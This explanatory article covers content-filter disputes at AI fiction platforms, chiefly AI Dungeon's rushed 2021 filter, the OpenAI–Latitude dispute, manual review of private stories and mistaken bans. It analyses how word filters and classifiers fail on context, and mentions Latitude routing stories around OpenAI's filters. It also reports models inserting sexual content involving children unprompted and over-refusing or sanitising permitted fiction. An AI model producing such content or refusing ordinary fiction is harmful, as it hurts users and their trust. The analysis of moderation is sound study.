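# Content-filter disputes at AI Dungeon, Character.AI, NovelAI and other AI fiction platforms

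## How does an AI fiction platform work, and where can its text be filtered?

AI fiction platforms are websites and apps where people write stories or act out scenes with a language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue any text it receives. Given the opening of a war story, it produces a plausible next paragraph. Since 2021, several of these platforms have fought with their users over what the model may write, who may read private stories, and whether adults and children should get the same service. Most of these disputes concern filters. A filter is software, separate from the model, that blocks or replaces what the user types or the model writes.

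The three platforms that come up most often are quite different products. AI Dungeon, made by the company Latitude, is a text adventure in which the player types what the hero does or says and the model narrates what happens next. NovelAI is a co-writing tool. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* describe a default "Storyteller" mode, in which the user's sentences and the model's run together in one document. It also has a text-adventure mode. Character.AI is a chat service where users exchange messages with characters that they or other people have invented.

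### One turn of a story

Suppose someone on AI Dungeon is playing a medic in a war story. Shrapnel has just hit an adult soldier named Hale, and the player types that the medic drags him behind a wall, cuts his shirt open and presses both hands on the wound.

That line alone gives the model very little to go on. The model has general knowledge from its training, such as what shrapnel does and how medics talk, which Anthropic calls "parametric memory" in its teaching material. But it retains nothing of this story from one turn to the next, so the platform's software has to send the relevant text again every time. The context window limits how much recent text the model can take into account when it writes the next passage. Platforms measure it in tokens, the fragments of words that models work with. NovelAI estimates about four characters to a token, and its windows range from 3,072 tokens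 on the cheapest subscription to 8,192 on the most expensive. AI Dungeon's *AI Models and their Differences* lists windows from about 2,000 tokens, for free players on some models, to 128,000 for the top subscribers.

A long story soon exceeds a small context window, so the software has to leave some text out. AI Dungeon's *What goes into the Context sent to the AI?* describes how it chooses. The software first includes the standing instructions to the model, the "Plot Essentials", a summary of the story so far, a note on style, and the player's last action. If these are too long, it trims them to 70% of the window. About a quarter of the remaining space goes to "Story Cards", which are notes on people and places that the software adds when certain trigger words have appeared in recent turns. About half goes to the story text itself, counting back from the latest action. The last quarter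 goes to a "Memory Bank", from which the software picks the memories most relevant to what the player has just done.

Some arithmetic shows how tight this is. Say a free player has a window of 4,000 tokens, and the instructions and notes use 1,000 of them. Of the 3,000 that remain, recent story text gets about 1,500, or roughly a thousand words. If Hale joined the company five thousand words ago, nothing about his arrival reaches the model unless a card, a memory or the summary mentions it. (Players experience this as the AI "forgetting", as AI Dungeon's *What is the Memory System?* puts it.)

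The software now sends the assembled text to the model. The story may be encrypted in storage, but a model cannot process encrypted text, so this part has to be sent in readable form. The model calculates how probable each possible next token is, and the software draws one and adds it to the text, repeating these steps until the passage is long enough. Because each token is drawn this way, the same context yields a different continuation on each run. AI Dungeon uses this to generate several possible responses to each input, so that if one fails the filter it can deliver another, according to its article *How does content moderation work?*. Hale might groan and ask for water in one candidate, lose consciousness in another, and have the medic find bone in his wound in a third. The player sees one of them, and the software includes that passage in the story text it sends on the next turn.

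### The model, and who controls it

The candidates depend a good deal on how developers trained the model. The European Open Source AI Index, a catalogue of openly available models, suggests thinking of training as at least two phases. The first phase produces a base model, a language model that developers have trained only to continue text and have not yet taught how to behave. A base model given a war story continues it the way other war stories go, including descriptions of wounds.

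The next phase is fine-tuning, further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts to change a model's style or behaviour. AI Dungeon's model Muse started as a base model from the French company Mistral, and Latitude fine-tuned it for stories about characters and their relationships. Developers of general-purpose chatbots usually add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and the training pushes the model towards the kind of answer they prefer. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* quotes Anthropic's description of the stage after initial training as the one that turns "a predictive text model into an AI assistant". This training suits a chatbot but may be less suitable for narrating a story set in a field hospital, for example, because the assistant's tactful habits carry over into the fiction.

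A platform that did not train its own model can rent one through an API, a paid connection to a model that runs on its supplier's computers. The story text then passes through those computers, where the supplier can filter it. The supplier can also retrain the model, or cut the platform off if it breaks the supplier's rules. AI Dungeon has offered ChatGPT, but according to AI Dungeon's *What are the AI Safety Settings?*, players could use it only at the game's two stricter content settings, while other models also worked at the "Mature" one. AI Dungeon gave no reason there, but the restriction probably comes from limits set by OpenAI, which supplies ChatGPT.

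The alternative is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine its output) anyone can download, run and modify. The developer may attach a licence, but cannot inspect or stop an individual story because the model runs on other people's computers. NovelAI runs both open models and its own on computers rented from CoreWeave. Character.AI developed a family of models called Kaiju. According to AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment*, it shifted in 2025 towards building on open-source models. AI Dungeon now lists mostly fine-tuned open-weight models.

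### Where someone can intervene

A developer or platform can restrict a story at about eight points between training the model and showing the passage on the screen. These points differ most in what the user sees.

The earliest place to filter text is the training data. OpenAI (2025) describes filtering child sexual abuse material out of the text and images from which its models learn. Few people object to that, but a developer can remove other material in the same way. If it removed graphic violence, the model would write that Hale bleeds "badly" and give no further detail. The user would see vague prose without any notice, and couldn't tell whether the omission was deliberate or the model was weak.

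The next stage is behavioural training, meaning RLHF and other fine-tuning that teaches the model what to avoid. Its most visible effect is a refusal, in which the model itself writes an apology, and perhaps an offer of something gentler, instead of continuing the story. A less obvious effect, which users call positivity bias, is a tendency to keep stories pleasant and to protect characters from failure or harm. For example, Hale's wound turns out to be a scratch, or a helicopter lands within two sentences. AI Dungeon advertises one of its models, Equinox, as having "reduced refusals", and offers others that developers have trained for darker stories.

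Users often confuse a model's refusal with a block by a filter. A refusal is text that the model writes, so trying again may produce a different result, and switching models may remove the problem. A block comes from a separate program that the platform can use with any model. A player who wants to complain about an interrupted story needs to know which one happened, because the platform usually chose the filter, while a refusal may come from how a supplier trained the model.

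An input filter checks the user's text before the model receives it. The software looks for forbidden words or passes the line to a classifier, a trained program that scores how likely a text is to belong to a category such as sexual content. A line that fails the check never enters the story. On Character.AI, the user then sees the notice "Your message may not meet our community guidelines and wasn't sent", according to ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms and policies.

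A platform can check the output after the model writes it and before the user reads it. AI Dungeon has described sending each output to an outside company, Hive, whose classifier returns a safety score. The player chooses a threshold of Safe, Moderate or Mature, which correspond roughly to the film ratings PG, PG-13 and R. A separate, fixed boundary prohibits content that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children. The player sees a message only if no candidate output passes. The message explains that the AI could not produce a response within its boundaries and suggests ways to continue. *Character AI Filters are Ruining the Fun*, a RoboRhythms blog post, reproduces the equivalent notice from Character.AI, which reads "Sometimes the AI generates a reply that doesn't meet our guidelines" and invites the user to report a possible "false positive".

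A false positive is permitted text that a filter wrongly blocks or flags. The medic's cut shirt and hands on bare skin could get a high score from a classifier for sexual content, although the scene is first aid. A false negative is prohibited text that a filter lets through. Both happen in practice. AI Dungeon admits that players "sometimes encountered uncomfortable situations" with its older Safe Mode switched on, and Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warns that characters on Character.AI sometimes use suggestive language without any prompting. The classifier returns only a number, so somebody has to pick the cut-off. With a given classifier, a stricter cut-off catches more prohibited text but also blocks more permitted text.

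Generating spare candidates partly solves this problem. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks one acceptable war passage in ten, and the platform generates three candidates. If the errors were independent, the filter would block all three only once in a thousand turns. But all three continue the same scene, so whatever raised the score of one will probably raise the others. Spare candidates should therefore help a good deal when an unlucky phrase triggers the filter, and much less when the story's whole situation raises the score.

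In manual review, human staff or contractors read users' text. Users normally see no sign of this at the time, and may learn of it only from a later warning or the platform's published policy. Practice varies widely. AI Dungeon states that its team reads players' input only with permission, for support, or when players submit it as feedback, a position it took after the dispute over its 2021 filter. ConductAtlas's copy of Character.AI's guidelines provides for both automated moderation and human review.

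A platform can also act against a user's account. Character.AI's rules, which ConductAtlas captured in May 2026, allow it to remove content, issue warnings, suspend accounts and, in serious cases, ban users permanently or report them to the police. A banned user loses access to the whole service, including the medic's story, even if something else caused the ban. The same rules prohibit depictions of gore and pornographic content, so a detailed enough account of Hale's injury could in principle count against its author. AI Dungeon says it imposes no flags, suspensions or bans for anything in private, single-player play.

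AI Dungeon does impose rules on published work. Before a player can share a scenario (the opening from which others start their own adventures), an AI rates it, and a player who disagrees can request human review. Under AI Dungeon's *Community Guidelines*, the war story could receive almost any rating. "Everyone" excludes realistic injury, "Teen" allows injury without gore, and "Mature" covers realistic war narratives such as *All Quiet on the Western Front*. A scenario that dwells on the wounds and the suffering becomes "Unrated". Moderators may change an incorrect rating and lock it. For worse violations, they can stop publication, restrict the author's right to publish, or ban the author. AI Dungeon also asks authors to mark published stories as NSFW ("not safe for work") where appropriate. Although people mostly use that label for sexual material, AI Dungeon also applies it to explicit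 violence, so Hale's story might need it.

Finally, restricting content by age depends on age assurance, which means any method of estimating or verifying a user's age. The lightest method is a box to tick, as when AI Dungeon asks players to confirm that they are 18 or over before they turn on the Mature setting. *Urgent Help and Support Services*, from the character-chat platform CHAI, lists an age estimate from a selfie and a check of a government photo ID. Young users may then get a milder story or none at all. Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI had decided to end open-ended chat for under-18s, while OpenAI has ChatGPT estimate users' ages and reduce graphic violence and violent role play for accounts that appear to belong to minors. These estimates can be wrong in the same two directions as any other classifier's. If the system takes a thirty-year-old for fifteen, she may find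 Hale's wound toned down and would have to look in her account settings to learn why.

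## Why did AI Dungeon start filtering in 2021, and why did players revolt?

Nick Walton, a computer science student at Brigham Young University, started AI Dungeon as a hackathon project. He had been playing Dungeons & Dragons with his brothers and wanted a computer to act as the dungeon master, the human referee who decides what happens when a player tries something unexpected. His first version, released in April 2019, used OpenAI's language model GPT-2, and much of what it wrote was barely coherent. 50 Years of Text Games' *2019*, a history of the game, describes how he tried again late that year with a much larger GPT-2. He fine-tuned it on branching stories from ChooseYourStory.com and replaced the menu of options with a box where players could type anything. A hundred thousand people played within a week. Walton and his brother Alan founded Latitude to run the game, which passed a million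 players by February 2020.

In June 2020 Latitude gave paying subscribers access to OpenAI's GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 and told far more coherent stories. More than a million people were playing each month by that summer, according to figures from Walton in Publishers Weekly's *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (2020). GPT-3 also made Latitude more dependent on OpenAI, because GPT-2 was an open-weight model but GPT-3 was available to Latitude only through OpenAI's API. By early 2021 OpenAI was Latitude's only supplier of language models.

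Sexual stories had been part of the game from the beginning, and the model often introduced sex unprompted. When a reporter for the magazine Utah Business first tried the game with the default Safe Mode off, an adventure about a princess rescuing her kingdom soon became extremely graphic. Walton told the magazine in February 2021 that Latitude hadn't expected this. He said that programmers of a traditional game start with nothing and add each thing that can happen, whereas with a language model "you start out with everything possible" and then have to work out how to constrain it. He said he wanted to give players ways to avoid content they disliked but had no intention of policing their stories.

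A security researcher who accessed Latitude's stored data through a flaw in its systems estimated that about a third of the stories were sexually explicit and about half were NSFW, Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* reported. Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team in the spring of 2021, later cited an analysis that put the explicit share above 30%. He doesn't name the customer in his 2025 New York Times essay, also published by DT Next as *Moral hazard*, but he describes a prominent text-based role-playing game that is almost certainly AI Dungeon. He doesn't say who did the analysis either, so both figures may come from the same person.

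### Two accounts of the cause

OpenAI and Latitude have explained the origin of the filter differently. OpenAI told Wired, in an account summarised by Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, that a new monitoring system had shown some players typing words that led the game to generate sexual encounters involving children, and that it had asked Latitude to act immediately. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "Content moderation decisions are difficult in some cases, but not this one," and added that nobody wanted this future for AI.

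Latitude gave its version two years later in *OpenAI and Filters*. It says it learned in early 2021 that players were publishing stories that depicted the sexual exploitation of children, and that it initiated talks with OpenAI about the problem. OpenAI then decided to change its content policy to prohibit such stories, and Latitude says it agreed with the decision.

These accounts can be partly reconciled, because each company may well have found the problem on its own. Latitude could see the adventures players published through Explore, the game's sharing section, while OpenAI could examine text that passed through its API, including private play. Adler's essay partly supports OpenAI's version, since he describes his team discovering the stories. But he dates this only to the spring, and Latitude dates its own discovery only to "early 2021", so the dates are too imprecise to show who was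 first.

The companies also seem to disagree about whether the stories broke an existing rule. Utah Business reported in May 2021 that OpenAI had raised concerns about violations of its terms of service, whereas Latitude describes a policy that changed after the talks began. How much blame each company deserves depends on whether Latitude had been neglecting an old rule or OpenAI had changed the terms for a customer that was already cooperating. I would not put much weight on either version, since both come from interested parties. But in February, about two months before the filter, Walton was saying that Latitude would not police players' stories, which suggests that the pressure to scan private ones came from OpenAI.

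Whoever spoke first, OpenAI set the deadline. Latitude says it had to either write its own filter in a very short time or adopt OpenAI's filters, which also barred sex and fantasy violence, so AI Dungeon had evidently been running without them until then. Players fought monsters with swords, and perhaps half the stories were NSFW, so OpenAI's filters would have blocked a large part of what people came for. Latitude's own filter could in principle block only the one prohibited kind of story.

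Latitude could also have refused, but it believed OpenAI might then cut off its access. "The risk of getting shut down was real," it wrote. Open-weight models existed by then, and NovelAI, which appeared soon after the filter, built on one of them, GPT-Neo. But moving a game with more than a million players to a different model would presumably have taken longer than writing a filter. So Latitude wrote a filter, and by its own description rushed it.

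### The test and the statement

Latitude switched the filter on as a test on 26 April 2021 without announcing it. Some players' NSFW stories stopped with the message "The AI doesn't know what to say", which didn't mention a rule or explain how to continue. Players compared notes on Reddit and Discord and worked out that the test affected stories involving minors or bestiality. They also began to speculate about censorship and about who could see their writing.

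Latitude published a statement the next day, admitting that it had given no warning and had caught even the community's own moderators off guard. It said the test was meant to stop people using AI Dungeon to create child sexual abuse material, which it said its policies already prohibited. It defined this material broadly, to include "suggestive" content and fantasy characters who appear to be minors. According to TechSpot, Latitude promised to keep supporting "consensual adult content, violence, and profanity". Screen Rant (2021) quotes its commitment to "freedom of thought and expression" alongside its "zero tolerance" for sexual content involving minors.

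Latitude also said in the statement that it reviewed flagged content, in both private and published stories, to improve the system, enforce its policies and comply with the law. It then explained on Discord that staff would stop reading if a flag looked mistaken. If the flag looked correct, they "may look at the user's other stories" for signs of prohibited use, so one correct flag could expose everything a player had written.

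Walton tried to reassure people by telling Vice that staff looked at stories only in the "very few cases" that broke the terms of service. In those cases, he said, a Latitude developer checked whether the automated system had been accurate.

This isn't entirely reassuring, because staff can't tell whether a flag is accurate without reading at least some of the story. The amount of private text they see therefore depends on the number of flags, not the number of violations. Suppose, hypothetically, that one story in a thousand breaks the rule, and that the filter catches all of these but also wrongly flags one in a hundred of the others. Out of 100,000 stories, it would flag 100 that broke the rule and about 1,000 that didn't. Staff would have to open all of the roughly 1,100 flagged stories to find out which were which, so they could read innocent people's stories fairly often even if violations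 were very rare.

### The backlash

Utah Business reported on the next three weeks. AI Dungeon's Google Play rating, once as high as 4.8, fell to 2.6 and was still dropping. Memes attacking Latitude filled the game's subreddit. The argument went on day and night on the unofficial Discord server, until the moderators effectively closed it for a time so they could sleep. Players also cancelled their subscriptions. The magazine gives no total, but its reporter watched NovelAI's Discord server grow from nothing to more than 6,000 members in a few days, before NovelAI had a product.

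Players deliberately set out to lower the game's rating, so the 2.6 shows how angry and organised they were but is weak evidence of what the average player thought. The 4.8 was the game's highest rating and may not have been its rating the day before the test. The subscribers who left are better evidence of serious discontent than one-star reviews, because they gave up a model that had no obvious equal at the time.

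### What the players objected to

Players complained that the filter blocked harmless stories. One player, whose character was a mother, told Vice that the filter stopped the AI from mentioning her children at all, even when she hugged them goodbye before work. The phrase "8-year-old laptop" also notoriously triggered the filter. Walton agreed at the time that the flags Vice showed him were errors.

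Reports differed on how common these errors were. Screen Rant thought that they seemed to be the exception and that the system mostly worked. Players' screenshots on Reddit gave the opposite impression, but people rarely post screenshots of a filter working properly. Both impressions could be accurate, because a story takes so many turns. If a filter wrongly blocked only one passage in a hundred, someone who played two hundred turns in an evening would still run into it about twice. Latitude's later account supports the players' impression. The company conceded that even people who understood OpenAI's policy had difficulty creating stories because of all the false positives, and that its automatic bans caught some players by mistake.

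The filter also missed passages that it clearly should have flagged, as screenshots found by Vice showed. This made its false positives harder to excuse, since a player could lose a scene about family life while the game still produced the material the filter was meant to stop.

Players' objection to manual review was more fundamental, because a better filter would not have resolved it. AI Dungeon had felt private. One man told Vice that he used it to explore sadomasochistic fantasies his wife didn't share, as a way of dealing with his frustrations without being unfaithful to her. CabbieCat, a player whom Vice describes as a survivor of child sexual assault, called the game an excellent therapeutic tool because a person can pause or edit a scene whenever it becomes too much. CabbieCat compared the new policy to discovering "a hidden camera in the bedroom".

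That second case shows that the policy would be hardest on some of the people whom a ban on such material might seem meant to respect. Someone who writes about their own childhood abuse is especially likely to trigger a filter that looks for child abuse, and the flag might even be correct if the definition ignored why the person was writing. Staff could then read that person's other stories.

Latitude wrote that players had made it "loud and clear" that manual review was an invasion of privacy, that it agreed, and that it ended the practice in August 2021. It also said that OpenAI had required the reviews. In April, Walton had defended them as a way to check the system's accuracy and remove prohibited content, but the remarks Vice printed don't mention a requirement from OpenAI. Both explanations could be true, but the claim about OpenAI comes only from Latitude.

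Players wanted fewer false positives, but they also wanted nobody to read their stories, and reading flagged stories is the most direct way to find out which flags are wrong. The solution is to let players decide which mistakes to submit. Walton said in April that Latitude was working on a way for them to report false positives, and AI Dungeon's present rule, which depends on players' permission, follows the same idea. A company that relies on volunteers will learn about its errors more slowly, and people whose most personal stories trip the filter may never report them. These drawbacks seem acceptable given what the players had been writing.

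Latitude's limited communication also angered players. The company admitted within a day that it should have announced the test, but Utah Business found that three weeks later it still hadn't addressed the community's concerns. Latitude had answered questions on Discord and Walton had spoken to Vice, but most players had to piece together the policy from screenshots and press reports. Latitude later agreed that it had failed to explain clearly what was going on and why.

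Latitude's *Taskup Data Incident* covers a contractor's leak of story fragments in May 2021. It says that OpenAI then required its own team to approve all communications, and that permission to disclose the leak took longer than Latitude would have liked. A rule like that could also explain some of the quiet after 27 April, though Latitude doesn't make that connection. But it can't explain everything. Latitude blames the delay in disclosing the leak partly on its lawyers' advice, and admits in *2021 API Vulnerability* that it took too long to tell players about the security flaw because it wanted to complete its findings first.

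Finally, players feared that the ban would spread. On the first day of the test, a Discord user called Wolfe wrote that almost everyone might accept a ban on underage content, but that the real problem was "the creeping nature of such censorship". Players had less reason to put months into a story if the rules could change halfway through. Latitude had promised to keep supporting other adult content, so at the time the fear was a prediction that the company could not keep its promise.

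Wolfe was right that the restrictions would grow, but the growth came from OpenAI, Latitude's supplier. Adler writes that OpenAI, after months of debate about user freedom, prohibited all erotic uses of its models. He says the team was worried about how strongly some users became attached to chatbots and what volatile sexual exchanges might do to people with mental health problems, not about erotica itself, and that it lacked the tools to manage these risks. Latitude did not adopt the wider ban as its own policy, and in August it agreed a way to route stories around OpenAI's broader filters. Latitude only partly controlled what it had promised on 27 April, and players had no way of knowing that.

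### The case for acting

Few of these players were defending sexual stories about children. Utah Business concluded that the restriction itself was not necessarily what angered people, and the players who spoke to Vice accepted that Latitude was obliged to moderate. A smaller group rejected the ban. In a tweet that TechSpot reproduced, one player asked how the ban would protect any real person.

There were good reasons to filter, even for someone who thinks private fiction harms nobody. Screen Rant reported that the model sometimes made innocent scenes with child characters sexual without any prompting from the player. A filter protected those players, and the usual appeal to a writer's freedom hardly applies to a scene the writer never wanted. Players had also publicly shared more than 70,000 scenarios through Explore, where anyone browsing could come across them.

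OpenAI, unlike a company that sells word processors, was composing the scenes with its own model on its own computers. It is hard to see how it could have found out about them and kept supplying the text while Latitude spent six months perfecting a classifier. Futurism reported the players' complaints about false flags and privacy but thought the problem was serious enough to justify extra caution. Latitude had about 20 employees, a deadline, and no other supplier.

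All this supports acting quickly to filter the model's output and take down published stories. It is a much weaker argument for automatic bans, or for searching the rest of a player's private writing after a single flag. It doesn't excuse the lack of warning, since Latitude could easily have posted a short announcement on 25 April. Altman was right that prohibiting this material was an easy decision, but most players were complaining about the difficult ones, which were how to detect it and what to do to the people whose stories contained it.

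### The apology

Players' resentment lasted well beyond the summer of 2021. When AI Dungeon was released on the games store Steam in July 2022, its $30 price started the dispute, but players also complained again about their stories being read. Latitude replied that the practice had ended. It also claimed that people who learned "what really went down" with OpenAI reacted with "surprise and empathy". TechRaptor's *AI Dungeon Steam Release Prompts Community Backlash* (2022) describes the tone of this claim as rather defensive.

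Latitude published a more generous apology in 2023. The company wrote that it was "deeply sorry", that it had been unprepared for its first major ethical challenge, and that its decisions had hurt many players and broken their trust. It had since parted with employees and consultants whose advice it no longer agreed with. It still partly blamed OpenAI, but accepted that it was accountable for choosing its partners.

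Latitude admits that community members had found unsafe text in the stories it used to fine-tune its model. It says it removed this text and trained a new model, but then found that OpenAI's base model also contained unsafe data. The AI therefore kept writing prohibited material into players' stories, and Latitude banned some players for passages they had not written.

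## Why did AI Dungeon's filter flag harmless stories?

Latitude later called its April 2021 filter "a simple filter solution" that it had executed poorly, but it didn't explain the rules. Players worked some of them out from the sentences it blocked. *AuroraPurgatio*, a May 2021 analysis by the player Aurora, called it a "RegEx-based filter". A RegEx, or regular expression, is a formula that describes a pattern of characters. Programmers can write regular expressions quickly, and computers can check every line of every story against them using almost no computing power, which suited a company with a deadline. But regular expressions match spelling, and whether a scene is acceptable depends mostly on its meaning.

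### Earlier word filters

Latitude had filtered by word before. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) describes an optional "safe mode" that discarded the AI's suggestions if they contained certain words. Some players found that it improved the game's erotic writing, because the text relied more on analogies and euphemisms. That makes sense because safe mode only removed continuations with blunt words and left the model's probabilities unchanged. A story heading for a sex scene still headed there, but players got the more inventive continuations that remained.

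In 2020 players also noticed Latitude experimenting with a filter that replaced the word "rape" with "respect". Latitude dropped the idea. Readers would still have recognised an assault from the rest of the scene, and the swap would have spoiled stories that treat the subject seriously, such as a courtroom drama about a rape trial.

### An age and a word nearby

TechSpot printed the notorious laptop sentence in full: "I turn on my 8-year-old laptop." A rule with two parts would catch it. The first part looks for a child's age, using a regular expression such as this one:

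`([1-9]|1[0-7])[- ]year[- ]old`

The first part matches any number from 1 to 17 followed by "year-old" or "year old". The second part looks for a term from a list of sexual words and phrases within, say, ten words of the age. That list could easily include "turn on". Only "my" separates "turn on" from "8-year-old", so both parts match and the filter flags the sentence. Neither part checks what is eight years old or what the player is turning on. This is a reconstruction, but it explains how a harmless sentence could trigger a filter for child abuse material.

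Small mistakes in a pattern cause more false matches. The expression above also matches "28-year-old", because it contains "8-year-old", unless a programmer adds a marker for the start of the number. TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki, blames AI Dungeon's errors on "the classic Scunthorpe Problem", named after an English town whose name contains an obscene word. It isn't clear whether Latitude's filter made this particular mistake.

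Other flagged lines suggest the lists were long. TechSpot reproduced a complaint that the filter had flagged a question mentioning a "green-jacket-wearing British boy", a phrase with no age and nothing sexual in it. The filter presumably counted "boy" as a sign of a child, and either its other list was very broad or it also searched the surrounding text. Vice described a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle, which the filter flagged just after the player swore. The swear word has a sexual meaning, which a word list can't distinguish from ordinary cursing.

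Adding exceptions would have fixed only the cases that someone thought of in advance or that players complained about. If Latitude had made the filter ignore the ages of laptops, it could still have flagged a story in which a man pours a 12-year-old whisky and kisses his wife.

The same design that could flag a mother hugging her children also misses scenes it should catch, when their meaning depends on something many pages back. In a murder mystery, for example, a nurse might poison a pot of tea in chapter one and offer a visitor a cup in chapter three. "She poured him some tea" contains no alarming word, and only a reader who remembers chapter one knows that it describes an attempted murder. Similarly, a story usually gives a character's age once and then uses her name, so a rule that needs the age and the other word close together can't connect them across several pages. If the programmer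 widens the distance to cover the whole story, the rule will flag almost any long story for adults that has a child somewhere in it.

### What a classifier adds

Developers train a classifier on many passages that people have labelled as acceptable or unacceptable, rather than relying on a list of words. The training adjusts the classifier until its scores roughly match the labels. Because it processes the whole passage, its score can reflect that "8-year-old" describes a laptop.

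AI Dungeon seems to have switched to a classifier in the summer of 2021. Wired reported in May that Latitude was no longer exempt from the filters OpenAI required most customers to use. TV Tropes dates the switch to the end of July. A mid-August statement by Latitude, quoted in Techdirt, refers to input that "triggers OpenAI's filter", so the new classifier was probably OpenAI's.

According to TV Tropes, the change produced more false positives, and players could no longer tell what had caused them. The wiki is a weak source for the number of errors, but the complaint about their causes is plausible. When a word rule blocks a sentence, the player can at least guess that the laptop's age triggered it, whereas a classifier returns a score without a reason.

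OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 was itself a language model. It labeled each passage with a single digit: 0 for safe, 1 for sensitive or 2 for unsafe. In *How does the content filter work?*, a forum thread by Giada, an OpenAI employee explained that the company had built the filter "to err on the side of caution". To limit errors, OpenAI's sample code accepted a 2 only if the model assigned it a probability above about 70%.

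The filter's results could be arbitrary. A developer, Osho, reported in *Content filter and logprobs labelling a bunch of animal names* that it had labelled as unsafe a list of animals that included a bee, a duck, an elephant and a whale. The list scored 70.16%, just above the 70.12% cut-off. The first reply on the forum told Osho that the list had passed, but another user pointed out that this reply had the comparison backwards.

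A classifier can also judge only the text the platform sends it. If AI Dungeon sends only the latest passage, the classifier has no record that a character's tea was poisoned earlier in the story. Missing context can also make an innocent passage look bad. A medic's hands on a soldier's bare skin might look sexual without the earlier paragraph about the shrapnel.

Sending the filter more of the story helps but creates other problems. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) describes how difficult it is to detect harmful material that is implicit or spread thinly through a long text. It also warns that checking a text one sentence at a time takes more computation and ignores how each sentence relates to those around it. *AprielGuard* (2025) tests the moderation model of the same name on long documents for this reason, hiding small amounts of harmful material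 in otherwise harmless text. A story of fifty thousand words presents the same difficulty, and the platform has to check it again after every turn.

### Rare breaches and many wrong flags

Even an accurate filter produces mostly wrong flags when breaches are rare. Latitude didn't publish its figures, so the ones in this example are invented. Players type 1,000,000 inputs, and 0.1% of them break the rule. The filter catches 95% of the breaches and wrongly flags 1% of the other inputs.

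If 1,000 of a million inputs are breaches and the filter catches 95% of them, it correctly flags 950. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless inputs, that adds 9,990 false flags. Only about 9% of the 10,940 flags are then correct, because harmless inputs outnumber breaches 999 to 1.

With a classifier, the platform can change this balance by moving the cut-off, or threshold. The table adds two more invented settings.

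| Threshold | Breaches caught | Breaches missed | Wrong flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (catches 99%, wrongly flags 5%) | 990 | 10 | 49,950 | 2% |
| Original (catches 95%, wrongly flags 1%) | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Lenient (catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.2%) | 800 | 200 | 1,998 | 29% |

The strict threshold catches 40 more breaches than the original but adds 39,960 wrong flags, or 999 for each extra breach caught. The lenient threshold removes four-fifths of the original's wrong flags but misses 150 more breaches. To reduce both wrong flags and missed breaches, the platform would need a better classifier or more context for the one it has.

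The best setting depends on what happens after a flag. If the software quietly generates another passage, a wrong flag does the player little harm, and a strict threshold may be reasonable. If a flag leads to a ban, even the lenient setting is indefensible, because about seven in ten flags would be against players who had done nothing wrong.

OpenAI still accepts that its testing tool will show warnings for some safe text, because this reduces the risk of missing harmful text, according to its help page *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe?* It has also set different thresholds for different subjects. *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails* (Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues, 2024) estimated these from about 270,000 results. The classifier flagged text at a score of about 0.24 for sexual content involving minors, 0.53 for other sexual content and 0.62 for violence. This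 pattern fits a policy of accepting more false positives where a miss would be worst, but it doesn't prove one, because the same score may not mean the same thing in different categories.

### Bans for text the AI wrote

Some of Latitude's mistaken automatic bans followed from ordinary false positives. Others happened because the model had written the prohibited passage itself.

In those cases the filter could correctly flag prohibited text that the player had not written. The 950 correct flags in the invented example would include every passage in which the AI introduced the prohibited material on its own. TV Tropes says that such output was enough to suspend a player, which agrees with Latitude's account. The risk also grew as a story went on, because the software included any prohibited passage the model had written in the text for the next turn, and a language model tends to produce more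 of what is already in its text. Latitude should have been able to avoid at least some of these bans, because its software received the player's words and the model's words at separate steps.

According to Wired, players had noticed since AI Dungeon's early months that the game sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes, and they had posted examples online to alert others.

Aurora tried to find out where this came from. AI Dungeon's early code was public on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and had included the file of stories that Latitude used for fine-tuning. A program had collected the file's text from 93 interactive stories that Latitude picked by hand. Walton removed the file on 8 December 2019, but Aurora recovered it from the old versions that GitHub keeps, searched it with regular expressions and read the matching passages.

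The file contained fictional sexual assault, torture, racist passages, and the abduction and murder of children. It also contained sexual predation on minors, the subject the April filter targeted. Aurora concluded that Latitude was punishing its customers for material that its own fine-tuning had put into the game.

Aurora's analysis should be read with some care, because Aurora was openly hostile to Latitude and accused it of suppressing evidence and breaking privacy law. Much of the content it lists is violence, which Latitude had promised to keep allowing. Searching for patterns also has a weakness Aurora had criticized in the filter, which is that a match doesn't show how a story treats its subject. The removal of the file looks less suspicious given that Walton had confirmed on Twitter the day before that it was the training data and said he should probably move it.

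That tweet is good evidence for the GPT-2 version of the game, but it can't show that Latitude used the same file for GPT-3, which came out later. To test this, Aurora typed in the names of unusual characters from the file and found that the GPT-3 models cast them in their original roles. The test isn't conclusive, because the stories had been on a public website and GPT-3 might have learned about the characters there. But the same characters also turned up so often in normal play that they had become an in-joke among players, which is hard to explain without the fine-tuning.

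In its later apology, Latitude confirmed that its fine-tuning data contained unsafe material. It did not confirm Aurora's stronger claim that this data was the main source of the problem, and it also blamed unsafe data in OpenAI's base model. Neither company has published figures showing how much each source contributed. OpenAI has since used classifiers to filter its models' training text, but has acknowledged that classifying individual outputs reliably is difficult.

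It hardly mattered to the banned players which company was more to blame. Both had supplied parts of the model, and the players lost their accounts when it produced forbidden text.

### How current systems treat fiction

Before the latest models were released, Mahomed and colleagues ran 81 scripts from popular American television series through OpenAI's moderation classifier. It flagged 69% of them, including half of those rated TV-PG, a rating that warns only that a show may be unsuitable for younger children. It also flagged about 18% of the scripts that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote from summaries of the same series. The real scripts were roughly twenty times as long, which gave them many more chances to contain something objectionable, so the gap doesn't show that the models wrote much tamer scripts.

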